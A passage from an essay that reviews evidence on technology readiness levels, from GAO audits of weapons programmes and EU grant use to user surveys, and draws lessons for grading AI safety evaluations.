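Héder used only public documents, and hardly any of the projects that had to use the levels had finished by then. The study therefore can't show whether the levels changed which projects won money or how those projects turned out. It also can't show how reviewers judged a claimed level, since they may have had sensible unpublished standards. Héder concedes that it was too early to tell whether the policy was beneficial, harmful or neutral, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that there is a "high risk" of harm. The study's praise for the scale is no better supported. Héder infers from the scale's wide adoption in defence and space, and from the lack of critical papers, that it works well there, but an organisation may use a scale only because its biggest customer insists.

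*Scaling up ideas* (Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti, 2025), a European Commission study, examines how the Commission uses the levels in Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020. The project officers who oversee the grants generally consider the levels a good measure of technological progress, according to Science|Business' *European Commission report highlights the challenges of evaluating the maturity of EU*. But they have trouble verifying the levels that projects report because they lack the resources, tools and expertise, and the study calls for more guidance. This supports the complaint Héder made about assessment about eight years earlier, but not the prediction that the scale would do more harm than good, since the people who work with it seem to want to keep it. The difficulty of checking levels gives applicants an opportunity for abuse, but it doesn't show that they have taken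 it.

Some guidance has appeared, such as *Guiding notes to use the TRL self-assessment tool* (2024) from BRIDGE2HE, an EU-funded project. Because it is a guide to self-assessment, it helps applicants more than the officers who have to check their claims. The levels are likely to stay anyway. The text for the EU's next research programme keeps them for classifying projects and rules out grants for work above level 8. CESAER (2026), an association of technical universities, circulated that text with its proposed amendments.

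Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Héder. The closest is Mankins's answer when Lab to Market Leadership asked whether the scale suits fields such as quantum computing and AI. He thinks it does, as long as people keep asking what the technology is for. An atomic clock for a satellite has to meet different demands from one for a submarine. The evidence should differ too, with photographs and test results for hardware and trial runs for an algorithm. He calls assessment a "contact sport", a continuing negotiation between a technology's developers and its future users, and he dismisses overly precise scores such as a TRL of 4.77.

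Mankins would also have different people assign the grade as the level rises. An inventor's claim to level 3 or 4 deserves some trust if peer-reviewed papers support it, but scepticism is warranted when the inventor claims level 9. Before an algorithm is called ready to run a bank's financial software, the people who write and operate that software should have vetted it.

Mankins and Héder both think a level is close to meaningless without an application and evidence suited to it, but they differ on how to establish these. Mankins relies on negotiation, which made sense at NASA, where the mission planner took part and would suffer if the technology failed. In a grant competition the future user is often absent, so Héder wants written guides to establish the application and evidence instead.

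### Stating the requirement for an evaluation

AI safety evaluations look more like Horizon 2020 than like NASA in this respect, because Kwa's benchmark scale doesn't specify what grade any decision needs. If a company learns that its hacking test is at BRL 5, it can't tell from the scale whether that grade is high enough for a deployment decision.

The remedy is to write down the required grade first, separately for each test and each use. A hacking test would then need a higher grade to justify leaving safeguards out than to justify adding them. A drug regulator does something similar when it accepts a test only for a stated context of use. Grades would also need dates, for much the same reason that AgentStripes levels expire. "BRL 6" would become something like "BRL 6 for deciding whether this model needs protections against misuse by novices, with these tools and this prompting, as of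 September 2026".

Choosing the required level is difficult. NASA could draw on past handovers that had succeeded or failed, and it knew a good deal about how engines and circuits break. AI companies would need a comparable record of decisions in which an evaluation turned out to be right or wrong. Until they have one, a requirement such as "BRL 7" is a judgement about how much error a company can accept, and the people who would bear the consequences of that error should have a say in it, as NASA's mission planners did.

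## Programme statistics and user interviews: do readiness levels predict results, and do assessors agree?

NASA's managers arrived at their minimum levels by comparing handovers that worked with handovers that failed. Auditors and academics have since made similar comparisons using numbers, mostly on American weapons. Their work can be used to judge whether higher TRLs go with less trouble later (predictive validity) and whether assessors agree on the levels (reliability).

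### Twenty-three technologies, four products

GAO's 1999 audit, *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes*, helped bring the levels to the Pentagon. The auditors examined 19 technologies from five weapon programmes and four more from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. They asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it was first adopted for a product, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. GAO concluded that the levels were "reliable indicators" of how mature the technologies were and how well they later did.

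However, the audit gives cost and schedule results for only four products, which between them used 13 of the technologies.

| Product | Levels of its technologies at adoption | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

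The auditors' choice of cases made such a striking pattern likely. They picked companies known for developing advanced products quickly, and a mix of weapon programmes that had and had not run into problems. That is a sensible way to learn how good managers work, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often a low readiness level leads to an overrun.

The managers also knew the outcomes when they assigned the levels. A manager whose sensor has delayed a helicopter for ten years may well remember the sensor as less ready than it seemed at the time.

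Another problem is that the auditors used different starting points, taking the commercial levels at the start of product development and the military ones at programme launch, which usually comes several years earlier in the process. The weapons would therefore probably have had lower levels even if both groups of managers had been equally careful. Ford had spent more than ten years on voice controls before the Jaguar programme adopted them at level 8, so "none" in the last column means no delay after that work.

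The audit's best evidence comes from within the Comanche programme. The rotor and engine started at level 5 and caused few problems. The avionics and the infrared night sensor started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5. All four had the same customer and went through the same changes of scope and funding, which GAO blames for part of the helicopter's overrun. The comparison has only two technologies in each group, again graded with hindsight, but it is much fairer than comparing a helicopter with a car.

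### The study of 62 defence programmes

*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) describes a larger study, of 62 defence programmes, whose result is better known. Those that had reached level 7 or higher by the start of development finished almost on time and on budget. The others averaged 32% growth in development cost, a 30% rise in unit cost and a delay of 20 months.

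The original is GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), an annual review of weapon programmes, and its methods appendix makes the result look a good deal weaker. The auditors did assess 62 programmes, but only 37 entered the count of technology maturity at the start of development. Of those, 16% had all their critical technologies at level 7, which works out at six programmes. (For satellites, level 6 was enough, because it is so hard to test anything in space.)

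It is also wrong to describe the programmes as "finished", because many were still in development. The auditors compared each programme's first full estimate with its latest one as of January 2007, so a young programme could look good simply because problems had not had time to appear.

The averages depend heavily on the weighting. The headline percentages give more weight to expensive programmes, but a footnote gives simple averages, which count every programme equally.

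| Average change from first full estimate | Mature technology at the start | Immature technology at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Unit cost, weighted by programme cost | Under 1% | 30% |
| Unit cost, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

The gap in development cost remains either way, but most of the gap in unit cost does not, so a few large programmes with steady prices must account for much of the "under 1%". Unit cost is an odd measure of technical trouble because it also rises when the government buys fewer units. The V-22 aircraft's unit cost rose 170% while the planned order fell by half.

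It is also unclear whether level 7 is the right threshold. The Pentagon's own standard was level 6, and development costs grew by about 8.4% in the 32% of programmes that met it. That group presumably includes the six at level 7. If so, the programmes that had reached 6 but not 7 probably had fairly low cost growth, and much of the 32.3% growth came from programmes with a technology at level 5 or below.

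*Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) summarises a 2012 study by Dacus that found a similar pattern. Dacus measured how far the least mature technology in each project fell short of level 8. Where the shortfall was less than 3, meaning that every technology was at level 6 or above, projects ran an average of 7.7 months late and 3.2% over budget. The others averaged 31.2 months late and 35.5% over budget. The evidence for requiring level 6 instead of 5 is therefore better than the evidence for requiring level 7 instead of 6.

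In the 2007 review, programme offices assigned their own readiness levels. In most cases GAO did not check the levels or the choice of critical technologies, and it warns that a detailed review might have changed both. For older programmes, it was sometimes impossible to reconstruct the level.

Self-grading could bias the result in either direction. The same review describes managers who depend on continued funding and have reason to suppress bad news. If they inflated their levels at the start, some troubled programmes ended up in the mature group, which makes the levels look like worse predictors than they are. But if managers worked out the levels years later, after an overrun, they may have blamed immature technology for it, which would make the levels look like better predictors than they are.

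### Thirty-seven weapon systems and a null result

In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) statistically tested the official advice on 37 weapon systems. They compared two measures of maturity with changes in cost and schedule during engineering and manufacturing development, the stage in which a contractor turns a design into something it can build. Technology maturity was based on TRLs, and design maturity was based on the percentage of engineering drawings ready for release.

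Olechowski and colleagues reported that technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on delays. But Bakke and Haskins interpret the same study as showing that a mature design at the critical design review, usually held about midway through development, matters more than the TRL. This weakens the case for an elaborate scale, because design maturity can be measured by counting drawings, which takes much less judgement than assigning a readiness level.

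The evidence on cost is weaker than the evidence on delay. *Defense Acquisitions* reports no significance test for its cost figures. A later dissertation, *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*, states that research had shown a link between technology maturity and schedule, but that nobody had shown a statistically significant link between a system's overall technology maturity and cost growth.

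In *A framework for evaluating technology readiness, system quality, and program performance*, Azizian, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2011) found no significant correlation between carrying out formal technology readiness assessments and either the performance of defence programmes or the quality of their systems. A dissertation of the same title lists the performance measures as cost, schedule, customer satisfaction and productivity.

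This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because they studied whether programmes held an assessment, not what level it found. A programme that holds a careful review, learns that its main sensor is at level 3 and carries on regardless still counts as having held a review. The Pentagon had also required all new procurement programmes to use TRLs since 2001, which may have left few programmes without TRLs for comparison. Likewise, an outsider who hears that an AI company ran a hacking evaluation before a release learns very little without knowing the result and what the company did about it.

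These studies are less independent of each other than one might assume from their number. Bakke and Haskins point out that much of the research on TRLs draws on a limited number of US government programmes and several papers reuse the same NASA data.

### Prediction, cause and assurance

The weapons programmes that started with mature technology were not chosen at random, and the 1999 audit gives good reasons to think that they also differed from the others in other ways. Their managers could wait for a technology to mature or lower the weapon's requirements. When a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia-class submarine failed to mature as expected, the Navy settled for an existing one. The Comanche's managers could not do this, because the helicopter's requirements could only be met with the advanced sensors and avionics.

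So a high readiness level may partly reflect a patient customer or a modest design. More testing might help a rushed and overambitious programme, but it wouldn't make the programme less ambitious. And if managers reach high levels by asking for less, the system will perform less well, which figures for cost growth and delay don't measure.

GAO would reply that the order of the work matters in itself. A test that fails before product development starts holds up a small team in a laboratory, while one that fails afterwards holds up a large workforce designing and manufacturing the product. GAO cites industry experts who estimate that solving a problem before product development starts saves ten times as much as solving it later. That figure is only an estimate, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to both ambitious and modest projects.

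A budget office that only needs a forecast can set money aside for programmes with immature technology without knowing why they overrun. Dubos, Saleh and Braun have proposed a similar approach for spacecraft. Bakke and Haskins explain that the proposal uses past delays to estimate how much slack a schedule needs at each readiness level, and that a project adopting a technology at level 6 should allow 30% extra time.

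The cause of the correlation matters again when the level becomes a requirement. Managers who need a 7 to get started will look for ways to report one. They might choose an easier test or leave an awkward component off the list of critical technologies. Their programmes would then report a 7 without the patience or modest design that used to accompany it, so the old correlation would be a poor guide to their results.

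The studies support reading a low level as a warning, especially of delay, because nearly all the comparisons point in the same direction and the differences are large. They give much less support to reading a high level as an assurance. GAO describes programmes with the recommended knowledge as having "less risk--but not zero risk". The 1999 audit cited the Marine Corps' new amphibious vehicle as a good example, but by 2007 the vehicle, since renamed, had failed on reliability and its unit cost had risen by a third. A company that wants to release a model because a test found nothing alarming needs a high level to provide assurance.

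### What users complain about

For their 2015 paper, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people about using readiness levels. The interviewees worked at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, with seven listed under BP. The researchers sorted the complaints into 15 challenges, of which seven concern the complexity of systems, six concern planning and review, and two concern the validity of the assessment. Interviews on this scale can reveal problems but can't establish how common they are.

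One of the two validity problems is subjectivity. Organisations sometimes let the person leading a complex technology's development grade it, because that person often knows it best. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "inevitably" rate it higher than everybody else. The researchers mention several sources of bias, including optimism, competition for resources, a wish to avoid scrutiny, and the effort a developer has already put into the work.

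The other is imprecision. Words such as "demonstration" and "validation" don't specify which test to run, under what conditions, or what to conclude when a technology passes some tests and fails others. At Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition would come to a meeting wanting different evidence. One would ask for a particular test, and another would say a simulation was enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a handbook for technology readiness assessments, has an appendix on the definitions different organisations use.

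Project plans need to cover what happens when a technology misses the minimum level for the next stage. Managers can cancel the project, wait, or go ahead under a waiver. To go ahead at BP, they had to submit a report and collect 15 signatures, from engineers up to vice presidents. At the Pentagon, the official in charge of the milestone decides, based on the project manager's plan for reducing the risk. The researchers found no formal procedure at the other organisations, even though technologies often missed the minimum. A rule such as "nothing below BRL 6" would also need a named person who can grant exceptions and has to give reasons.

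A level also doesn't show how much work the next one will take. An engineering manager at BP gave the example of a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. If it needs new valves that nobody has tested under the sea, the valves are at level 3. The whole blowout preventer is then also at level 3 under the least-ready-part rule, and, in the manager's words, "Management gets a minor stroke." Yet engineers could get the valves to level 5 very quickly by testing them in a pressure chamber. The Comanche's avionics also started at level 3 and were only at level 5 after ten years of work.

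A closely related factor is confidence, meaning how likely a technology is to reach the next level at all. Most organisations judged this by gut instinct. Alstom was the only one the researchers found using a more systematic method. Its staff used the TRL as one input to an estimated probability of technical success, which they plotted against the expected commercial reward. Kwa's benchmark scale also leaves out effort and confidence. Two benchmarks could both be at BRL 4, one because it needs a few hundred harder tasks and the other because nobody knows how to measure the skill that matters.

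### How users rank the problems

Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues wanted to find out which problems mattered most. For *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), they sent a questionnaire to about 5,370 members of the International Council on Systems Engineering and advertised it online. Of the 190 responses, 167 were usable and 113 included a complete ranking.

Each respondent saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times. A respondent's score for a challenge is the number of times they picked it as most critical minus the number of times they picked it as least critical, so it can range from −5 to 5.

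| Challenge | The complaint | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Assessors grade components separately, but they have to work together | 1.83 |
| Interfaces | Nobody grades the connections between components | 1.47 |
| Changes | It is unclear how to regrade a proven system with a new part or in a new setting | 1.30 |
| Overall maturity | There is no good measure for the whole system | 0.88 |
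| Likelihood of progress | There is no method for judging whether a technology will reach the next level | 0.35 |
| Imprecision | The lines between levels are blurred | 0.35 |
| Effort to progress | There is no method for estimating what the next level will cost | 0.26 |
| Scope | It is unclear whether to grade everything or only critical technologies | 0.24 |
| Subjectivity | Assessors can read the short definitions in their own way | 0.15 |
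| Fit with development stages | It is unclear which level to require at which stage | −0.23 |
| Waivers | It is unclear when to let a project go ahead below the minimum | −0.81 |
| Acting on results | It is unclear which low levels to deal with first | −0.82 |
| Back-up plans | There is no standard way to plan for alternatives | −0.84 |
| Roadmaps | The levels are hard to combine with plans for future products | −1.47 |
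| Display | There is no agreed way to present the levels of a whole system | −2.67 |

Ninth place is weak evidence that subjectivity is a minor problem. The survey went mainly to systems engineers, whose job is to make components work together, so they could be expected to rank integration and interfaces highest. Tomaschek and colleagues also warn that the middle rankings mean little because the scores are close together and individual answers varied. Respondents picked subjectivity as most critical 123 times and as least critical 106 times, which suggests that they disagreed about it. By contrast, they picked waivers as most critical 60 times and as least critical 151 times.

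The ranking is also relative, so it doesn't measure how serious each problem is. An engineer who has seen only one assessment of each technology can't know whether a second assessor would have agreed with the first.

The complaint about integration also applies fairly well to safety evaluations. The tasks, test environment, prompting and scorer can each look fine on their own but fail when combined, as with the revealing variable name in OpenAI's protein test.

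The 2020 follow-up, *Technology readiness levels: Shortcomings and improvement opportunities*, combines 19 interviews at seven organisations with a survey that uses the same best-and-worst design. It again finds that system complexity matters most to users, but it appears to use the same interviews and survey, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

### Whether assessors agree

The 2015 paper called for research on whether TRL assessments are repeatable. There is little direct evidence, and the most relevant result is discouraging. Bakke and Haskins describe a 2009 survey by Robinson and colleagues in which technology developers and managers received the same data but gave assessments three levels apart. Three levels separate, for example, a rough assembly on a laboratory bench (level 4) from a prototype working in realistic conditions (level 7).

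Much of the disagreement was about the "relevant environment". Developers tended to think that testing in real environments cost too much, while programme managers thought simulations were too poor a substitute. Adding more assessors would not cancel out this kind of error, because a panel of only developers could agree perfectly and still give a rating three levels away from that of the managers who have to use the technology.

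Bakke and Haskins also ran a small survey, mostly of people who work in product development. They asked respondents to match 18 statements, each typical of a particular level, to the right level without looking up the scale. Respondents did best on levels 1 and 9, where 57% of the answers were correct. Answers were more scattered above level 4, with the most confusion around levels 5 to 7. Most respondents were beginners, who rated their own knowledge of TRLs at a median of 2 out of 5, so trained assessors would surely do better. Still, the important thresholds are at levels 5 to 7, and when Bakke and Haskins compared published descriptions of the levels, the 18 for level 5 varied more than those for any other level.

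In the 2007 review, about 12 of the 37 programmes had mature technology by the Pentagon's standard and about six by GAO's, which is one level higher. An assessor who is consistently one level more generous than a colleague could therefore reach a different verdict on roughly one programme in six.

Disagreement between assessors also affects the studies of prediction, because random errors in the levels weaken any measured link between level and outcome. Careful independent assessors might therefore produce levels that predict better than those in GAO's figures. Hindsight makes the link look stronger, and nobody has separated the two effects.

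When they saw the same files, the language models that graded agents for AgentStripes agreed with each other much more than Robinson's developers and managers did, but none of the models had anything to gain from a high grade. To learn how reliable a grade for safety evaluations would be, researchers should compare assessors with different interests, such as the team that built a test and an outsider who would bear the consequences if it were wrong.

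### What a study of safety evaluations would need

Nobody seems to have compiled even a rough equivalent of GAO's tables for safety evaluations. To do better than GAO, researchers would have to fix the grades before each release. Two assessors would grade every important test from the same file without seeing each other's grades, and neither could change a grade later. The company would also record what it had concluded from each test as a claim that could be shown to be false, such as that a model cannot break into a well-defended network without expert help.

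The researchers would then need outcomes to compare with the grades. Actual harm is a poor choice because serious cases are rare and safeguards make an absence of harm hard to interpret. If a company adds protections after a worrying score and no attacks follow, the score may have been right and the protections effective, or the model may never have been dangerous.

Checking the conclusion directly would be better. Some months later, a team with more time and better tools could try to get the model to do what the company had said it couldn't. For biology, the check might be a controlled trial with novices. Whoever judges the result shouldn't know what grade the original test received.

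The study would have to be fairly large. If 10% of the conclusions from highly graded tests were wrong, against 30% of those from tests with low grades, researchers would need about 60 conclusions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. GAO had only six programmes in its mature group. Conclusions about the same model also tend to be right or wrong together, so OpenAI's four biology tests of Astra would provide less evidence than four independent conclusions.

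Researchers would have to record how bold each conclusion was, because a company could build up an excellent record by testing only for dangers that its models obviously don't pose. Modest weapon programmes make TRLs look good in the same way. It would also be worth comparing the grade with a simpler measure, such as the number of hours that testers spent trying to draw out the capability. If the hours predicted errors better, as the count of drawings apparently did for weapons, companies could skip the grading.

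Cases where a company relies on a test below a minimum grade would be especially valuable as evidence. If every company enforced the minimum, there would soon be no conclusions from low-graded tests to compare with the rest, and no way to tell whether the minimum helped. Companies that waive it should therefore record the grade, the reason and what happened next.

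## Case reports: programmes whose readiness was misjudged

GAO also writes detailed reports on single weapons programmes, describing the grades managers assigned, the evidence for them and often what happened afterwards. These reports can show how an assessment goes wrong but not how often, because auditors tend to examine programmes that somebody is already worried about and are seldom asked to examine those whose grades were right and whose equipment works. Congress required yearly reports on the Army's Future Combat Systems because of its cost and technical difficulty, and a House committee requested a review of the Columbia-class submarine because of its expected cost.

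### Future Combat Systems

The Army began developing Future Combat Systems in May 2003. The new vehicles would be lighter than older ones, which relied on heavy armour, and would survive by using a network of sensors and radios to find and hit the enemy first. By 2008 the programme covered 14 kinds of vehicle, aircraft, sensor and missile as well as the network, and the Army expected it to cost about $161 billion.

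GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) cites the programme as a warning, saying that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature after five years and $12 billion. The figure matches the March 2008 report it comes from, but it depends on what counts as mature. GAO required level 7, a working prototype in operational conditions, which only two technologies had reached. The Pentagon preferred level 7 but accepted level 6, and at level 6 only 12 of the 44 were immature.

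The table shows the Army's ratings over six years. The total fell because the Army took some technologies off the list.

| Date | Critical technologies | Level 7 or above | Level 6 | Level 5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 (start of development) | 52 | 0 | 10 | 42 |
| August 2006 | 46 | 1 | 34 | 11 |
| July 2007 | 44 | 2 | 30 | 12 |
| January 2009 | 44 | 3 | 37 | 4 |

In the first row's programme, 42 critical technologies, four-fifths of the total, missed even the Pentagon's lower standard when development began. The Army went ahead anyway, expecting all of the critical technologies to reach level 6 by 2006. That year GAO warned that the programme still lacked mature technologies and firm requirements, which it should have had before development started.

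The Army disputed GAO's criticism. DefenceTalk, a military news site, quotes General Thompson as saying that the technologies "are where they need to be", with 35 of the 44 at level 6 and independent experts in agreement. The claim about independent experts is hard to reconcile with GAO's report that, in January 2009, independent reviewers had yet to confirm the ratings of 13 of the 37 technologies at level 6. Otherwise the two sides mostly agreed on the levels but disagreed about which level the programme needed, and more careful grading could not have settled that disagreement.

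Some of the ratings were also wrong. Between the start of the programme and 2008, the Army lowered seven of them. One was for the active protection system, which was meant to destroy incoming rockets before they hit a vehicle. The Army had rated it at level 6 based on a concept it later dropped, and the design it chose was only at level 5. In 2006 the Army predicted that 80% of the technologies would be at level 6 the following year, but only 73% were at that level or higher. GAO argued that progress was slow because discovery is unpredictable, not because the engineers were at fault, and that discovery should therefore happen before a programme commits to a schedule.

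Congress ordered a review in 2009 to decide whether the programme should continue, and one of the questions was whether every critical technology had reached level 6. According to the guide, the programme was cancelled in 2011 for several reasons, including technical challenges, cost, the Army's acquisition strategy and weak oversight. With so many causes, the cancellation doesn't show that requiring level 7 would have saved the programme.

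### The Columbia-class submarine

The Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines, which will eventually carry up to 70% of the country's strategic nuclear warheads. The price, including research and development, is about $128 billion. The first submarine has to begin patrols by 2031 because the existing fleet is wearing out.

In its 2015 readiness assessment, the Navy listed only two critical technologies. One removes carbon dioxide from the air on board, and the other is the Stern Area System, whose details are secret. In GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017), the auditors identified four more:

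- an electric drive, where most of the Navy's submarines have used a mechanical one
- a nuclear reactor intended to last for the life of the submarine
- the propulsor, which pushes the submarine through the water, together with the redesigned stern around it
- the compartment that holds the missile tubes

The Navy had given these four no readiness level at all, because it assesses only the technologies on its list.

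The Navy had left the electric drive, propulsor and stern off its list of critical technologies because it defined "critical" narrowly. A technology had to be a "technology development effort", which the Navy never defined. Its assessors agreed that the submarine depended on the electric drive and that the drive was new and unproven, but decided that it was not a development effort. They did not evaluate the missile compartment. They also never considered the reactor, because a separate office manages it and does not carry out readiness assessments. Yet the Navy's plan to replace 14 submarines with 12 relies on the new reactor to shorten maintenance.

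The Navy did have some basis for its definition. A 2011 Pentagon memo said assessments should cover "only technology maturity, as opposed to engineering and integration risk". But GAO points out that the same memo told programmes to use the Pentagon's broader definition of a critical technology.

The omission was also less reckless because the Navy was tracking three of the four technologies as "key technical efforts" and had plans to reduce their risks. Congress was less well informed, since the Pentagon relied on the Navy's assessment when it certified to Congress that the submarine's technologies had reached level 6. Under the rules at the time of the audit, the next formal report on the technologies was not due until after May 2020, by which time the Navy expected to have asked for another $8.7 billion.

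GAO's list is also debatable. The auditors judged the 2015 assessment against GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2016), a draft that came out a year later. Under the draft, a technology could be critical solely because it posed a major risk to cost, schedule or performance. The missile compartment qualified on that basis, although the auditors described it as "not new or novel". The final guide requires a critical technology to be new or used in a new way, so another assessor might reasonably leave the compartment out. That would still leave five critical technologies instead of two.

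Assessors can also overlook a technology because they know it well. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the technology in Crusader, a new artillery system, and was committing to product development too early. The Army had missed some of the critical technologies. According to GAO, the Pentagon attributed this partly to the Army's long experience with them.

By the time GAO published its review of the Columbia class, Congress had passed a law requiring more reports on the submarine's technology. A later GAO report found that early design and construction problems threatened the schedule and that the Navy's cost estimate was unreliable. These findings don't show that the incomplete list did any damage. The Navy had allowed 84 months to build the first submarine, much less than it had needed for any recent first submarine of a class, so delays would have been likely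 even with a complete list.

### Levels based on the wrong evidence

A technology can be on the list and still get the wrong level if the test was too easy. The Navy had this problem with an earlier electric drive, built for its Zumwalt-class destroyers. Before installing it, engineers tested it on land with only half of the ship's power and propulsion equipment. They found performance problems long after installation, when they ran the whole system at full power. A land test can be adequate if the load is realistic.

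For the Columbia class, the Navy planned to test a full-size drive at full power on land, which GAO thought should prevent a repeat. Then engineers found a manufacturing defect in the first motor that would take up to nine months to repair, and the Navy decided to begin the tests with a smaller motor. The smaller motor has the same electromagnetic properties, so it may be a good substitute for some purposes, but an assessor would have to decide which results apply to the full-size motor.

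The network for Future Combat Systems raised the same problem on a larger scale. The Army had tested it with 30 radios and other connected devices, but a brigade might need as many as 5,000. Networks of this kind perform worse as they grow, so success with 30 devices is weak evidence that the network would work with 5,000. The Army claimed level 6 for the networking protocols, but GAO reports that independent reviewers suggested the Army provide more justification.

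Separate readiness levels for a system's parts can hide how well the parts work together. The Future Combat Systems vehicles were supposed to have three layers of defence: the network would let soldiers see the enemy first, active protection would destroy whatever the enemy fired, and light armour would stop the rest. GAO warned that the Army would need to work out the combined effect if each layer fell 10% short. As an invented example, suppose each layer stops 80% of the attacks that reach it. Then 0.8% get through all three. If each layer falls 10% short and stops only 72%, 2.2% get through, nearly three times as many, and separate levels for the radios, the interceptor and the armour would not show this.

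Army engineers stopped tracking a technology's progress once it reached level 6, because they regarded the remaining work as system integration. GAO disagreed, since fitting a device into a real vehicle often means changing the device to suit the available space, weight and power. A poor fit can also force changes to the vehicle. Part of the Seawolf submarine had to be redesigned at extra cost because its combat system didn't fit within the space and weight that the Navy had reserved for it. The Navy's short list for the Columbia class also relied on a distinction between technology and integration, so separating the two seems to be a weakness in how people use the scale rather than one team's mistake.

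A related error is to rate a system at a higher level than its parts justify. The Army rated the programme's new radios at level 6, while the office developing them said three of their component technologies were not mature enough for that level. The guide's least-ready-part rule excludes such a rating.

Assessors sometimes carry over a level that is correct for one use to another. Both of the technologies that the Army rated at level 7 in July 2007 had reached that level elsewhere. One was medical equipment that the Army was already issuing to brigades equipped with a different vehicle, the Stryker. The other was Excalibur, a precision artillery shell that existing howitzers could fire but that might not be fully compatible with the programme's new cannon. GAO accepted both ratings but warned about integration. A stricter assessor could have rejected them, which would have put all 44 technologies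 below level 7.

### Accurate low grades that managers overrode

The Army's main mistake was to start full development in May 2003 with most of its technologies at level 5 or below. The decision was at fault, and a better scale would not have prevented it. The same is true of most of what went wrong with NPOESS, an environmental satellite programme. The Pentagon and the Department of Commerce committed to developing and producing the satellites when only one of the 14 critical technologies was mature. The contractor later found through more testing that one technology was less mature than it had thought, but this grading error was small by comparison. GAO attributes the programme's delays and cost increases to immature technology and optimistic cost estimates.

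The Pentagon approved the formal start of the Columbia-class programme in January 2017, when the Stern Area System was at level 4. The law requires a major defence programme's critical technologies to reach level 6 before its formal start, so the Pentagon granted a waiver. It has to notify Congress of such a waiver in writing within 30 days and review the programme at least once a year until the programme meets the requirement. This process leaves a record of who accepted the risk, though it doesn't prevent a bad decision.

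Whether an override is sensible depends largely on what managers can do if the technology fails. According to GAO, the Navy had existing equipment that could replace two components of the Stern Area System, although the submarine would then miss some of its requirements. A third component had no substitute, so the Navy would have to do without it if it failed. The Army was in a worse position because its fallback for the light armour was heavier armour, and its vehicles were already too heavy for the aircraft meant to carry them.

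The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft is a more encouraging case. None of its four critical technologies was mature when development began in 2004, but the programme had a mature backup for each that would still meet the minimum requirements. After a 2006 assessment again found the four immature, the programme changed all of them, which GAO credits with reducing the risk. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and the contractors expected a delay of 7 to 14 months. GAO accepts that nobody can say how much the original technologies would have cost, so the evidence that the change saved money is weak. But managers did change their plans in response to a low grade, which did not happen at the start of Future Combat Systems.

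### GAO's remedy

GAO's guide sets out a procedure for avoiding these errors. More than 180 experts helped to develop it, and GAO revised the 2016 draft after receiving over 400 comments. An assessment has five steps:

1. Prepare a plan and choose a team. The plan settles the definitions, the evidence that will count and what to do about disagreements. The team usually needs three to five experts from outside the programme.
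2. Identify the critical technologies, and record the reasons for including some and excluding others.
3. Assess each one. The team checks the item that engineers tested and the conditions of the test, and interviews the people who ran it. If the evidence is too poor, the team can decline to assign a level.
4. Write the report. Managers check the facts and respond in writing, and anyone who disagrees with a level has to provide evidence.
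5. Use the findings. Decision-makers should receive the report well before they have to decide, and they need a plan for every immature technology.

Several of these instructions respond directly to the errors in the case reports.

| Error | Example | What the guide recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Critical technology left off the list | Columbia's electric drive | Work through a breakdown of the whole system, and explain every exclusion |
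| Test too easy | Zumwalt's half-size test | Work out which stresses could make the technology fail in use, and check that the test included them |
| Parts graded without their integration | The layers of defence in Future Combat Systems | Consider how each technology could interfere with the systems it connects to |
| Level carried over to a new use | Excalibur | Reconsider a proven technology if its form, function or surroundings change |
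| Low grade overridden | NPOESS | Find a backup, or plan and budget for the work that remains |

The last recommendation works only if managers follow it. The guide calls it "unacceptable" to discover that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on schedule, but GAO can't stop managers from doing so.

According to GAO, a good assessment has four qualities. It is credible if the assessors understand the requirements, the conditions of use and the other technologies involved. It is objective if they are unbiased and rely on trustworthy evidence, and reliable if they follow a disciplined, repeatable process. It is useful if the report is detailed and arrives in time for someone to act on it.

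These are sensible qualities, but they mostly describe how to carry out an assessment. "Reliable" has a weaker meaning here than in measurement, because two teams could follow all five steps and still disagree about whether a smaller motor is a fair substitute. None of the four qualities requires evidence that past levels predicted how programmes turned out. A team that follows the guide is less likely to forget the reactor, which is a real improvement, but following it doesn't establish that the levels are accurate forecasts.

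Levels also go out of date. The experts GAO consulted thought a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. This range is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is much stricter than the twelve months AgentStripes allows.

The guide also warns about what it describes as pervasive optimism. Managers may fail to look closely at a technology because they think lessons from earlier programmes will protect them. They may also accept an immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding. Contractors have a similar incentive before the government awards a contract. GAO mentions what it calls anecdotal reports that managers and developers have influenced ratings because of budgets, schedules and other pressures. The incentive is clear, though, because organisations judge managers on whether they deliver on time and within budget.

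Its main solution is an independent team whose members sign statements of independence. But the programme manager often recruits that team, and the manager or the technology's developer writes the first draft of the plan and usually the first list of critical technologies. The team can change both, but it has to notice what is missing. The Columbia class programme left a whole reactor off its list. It would be safer if whoever relies on the result chose the team.

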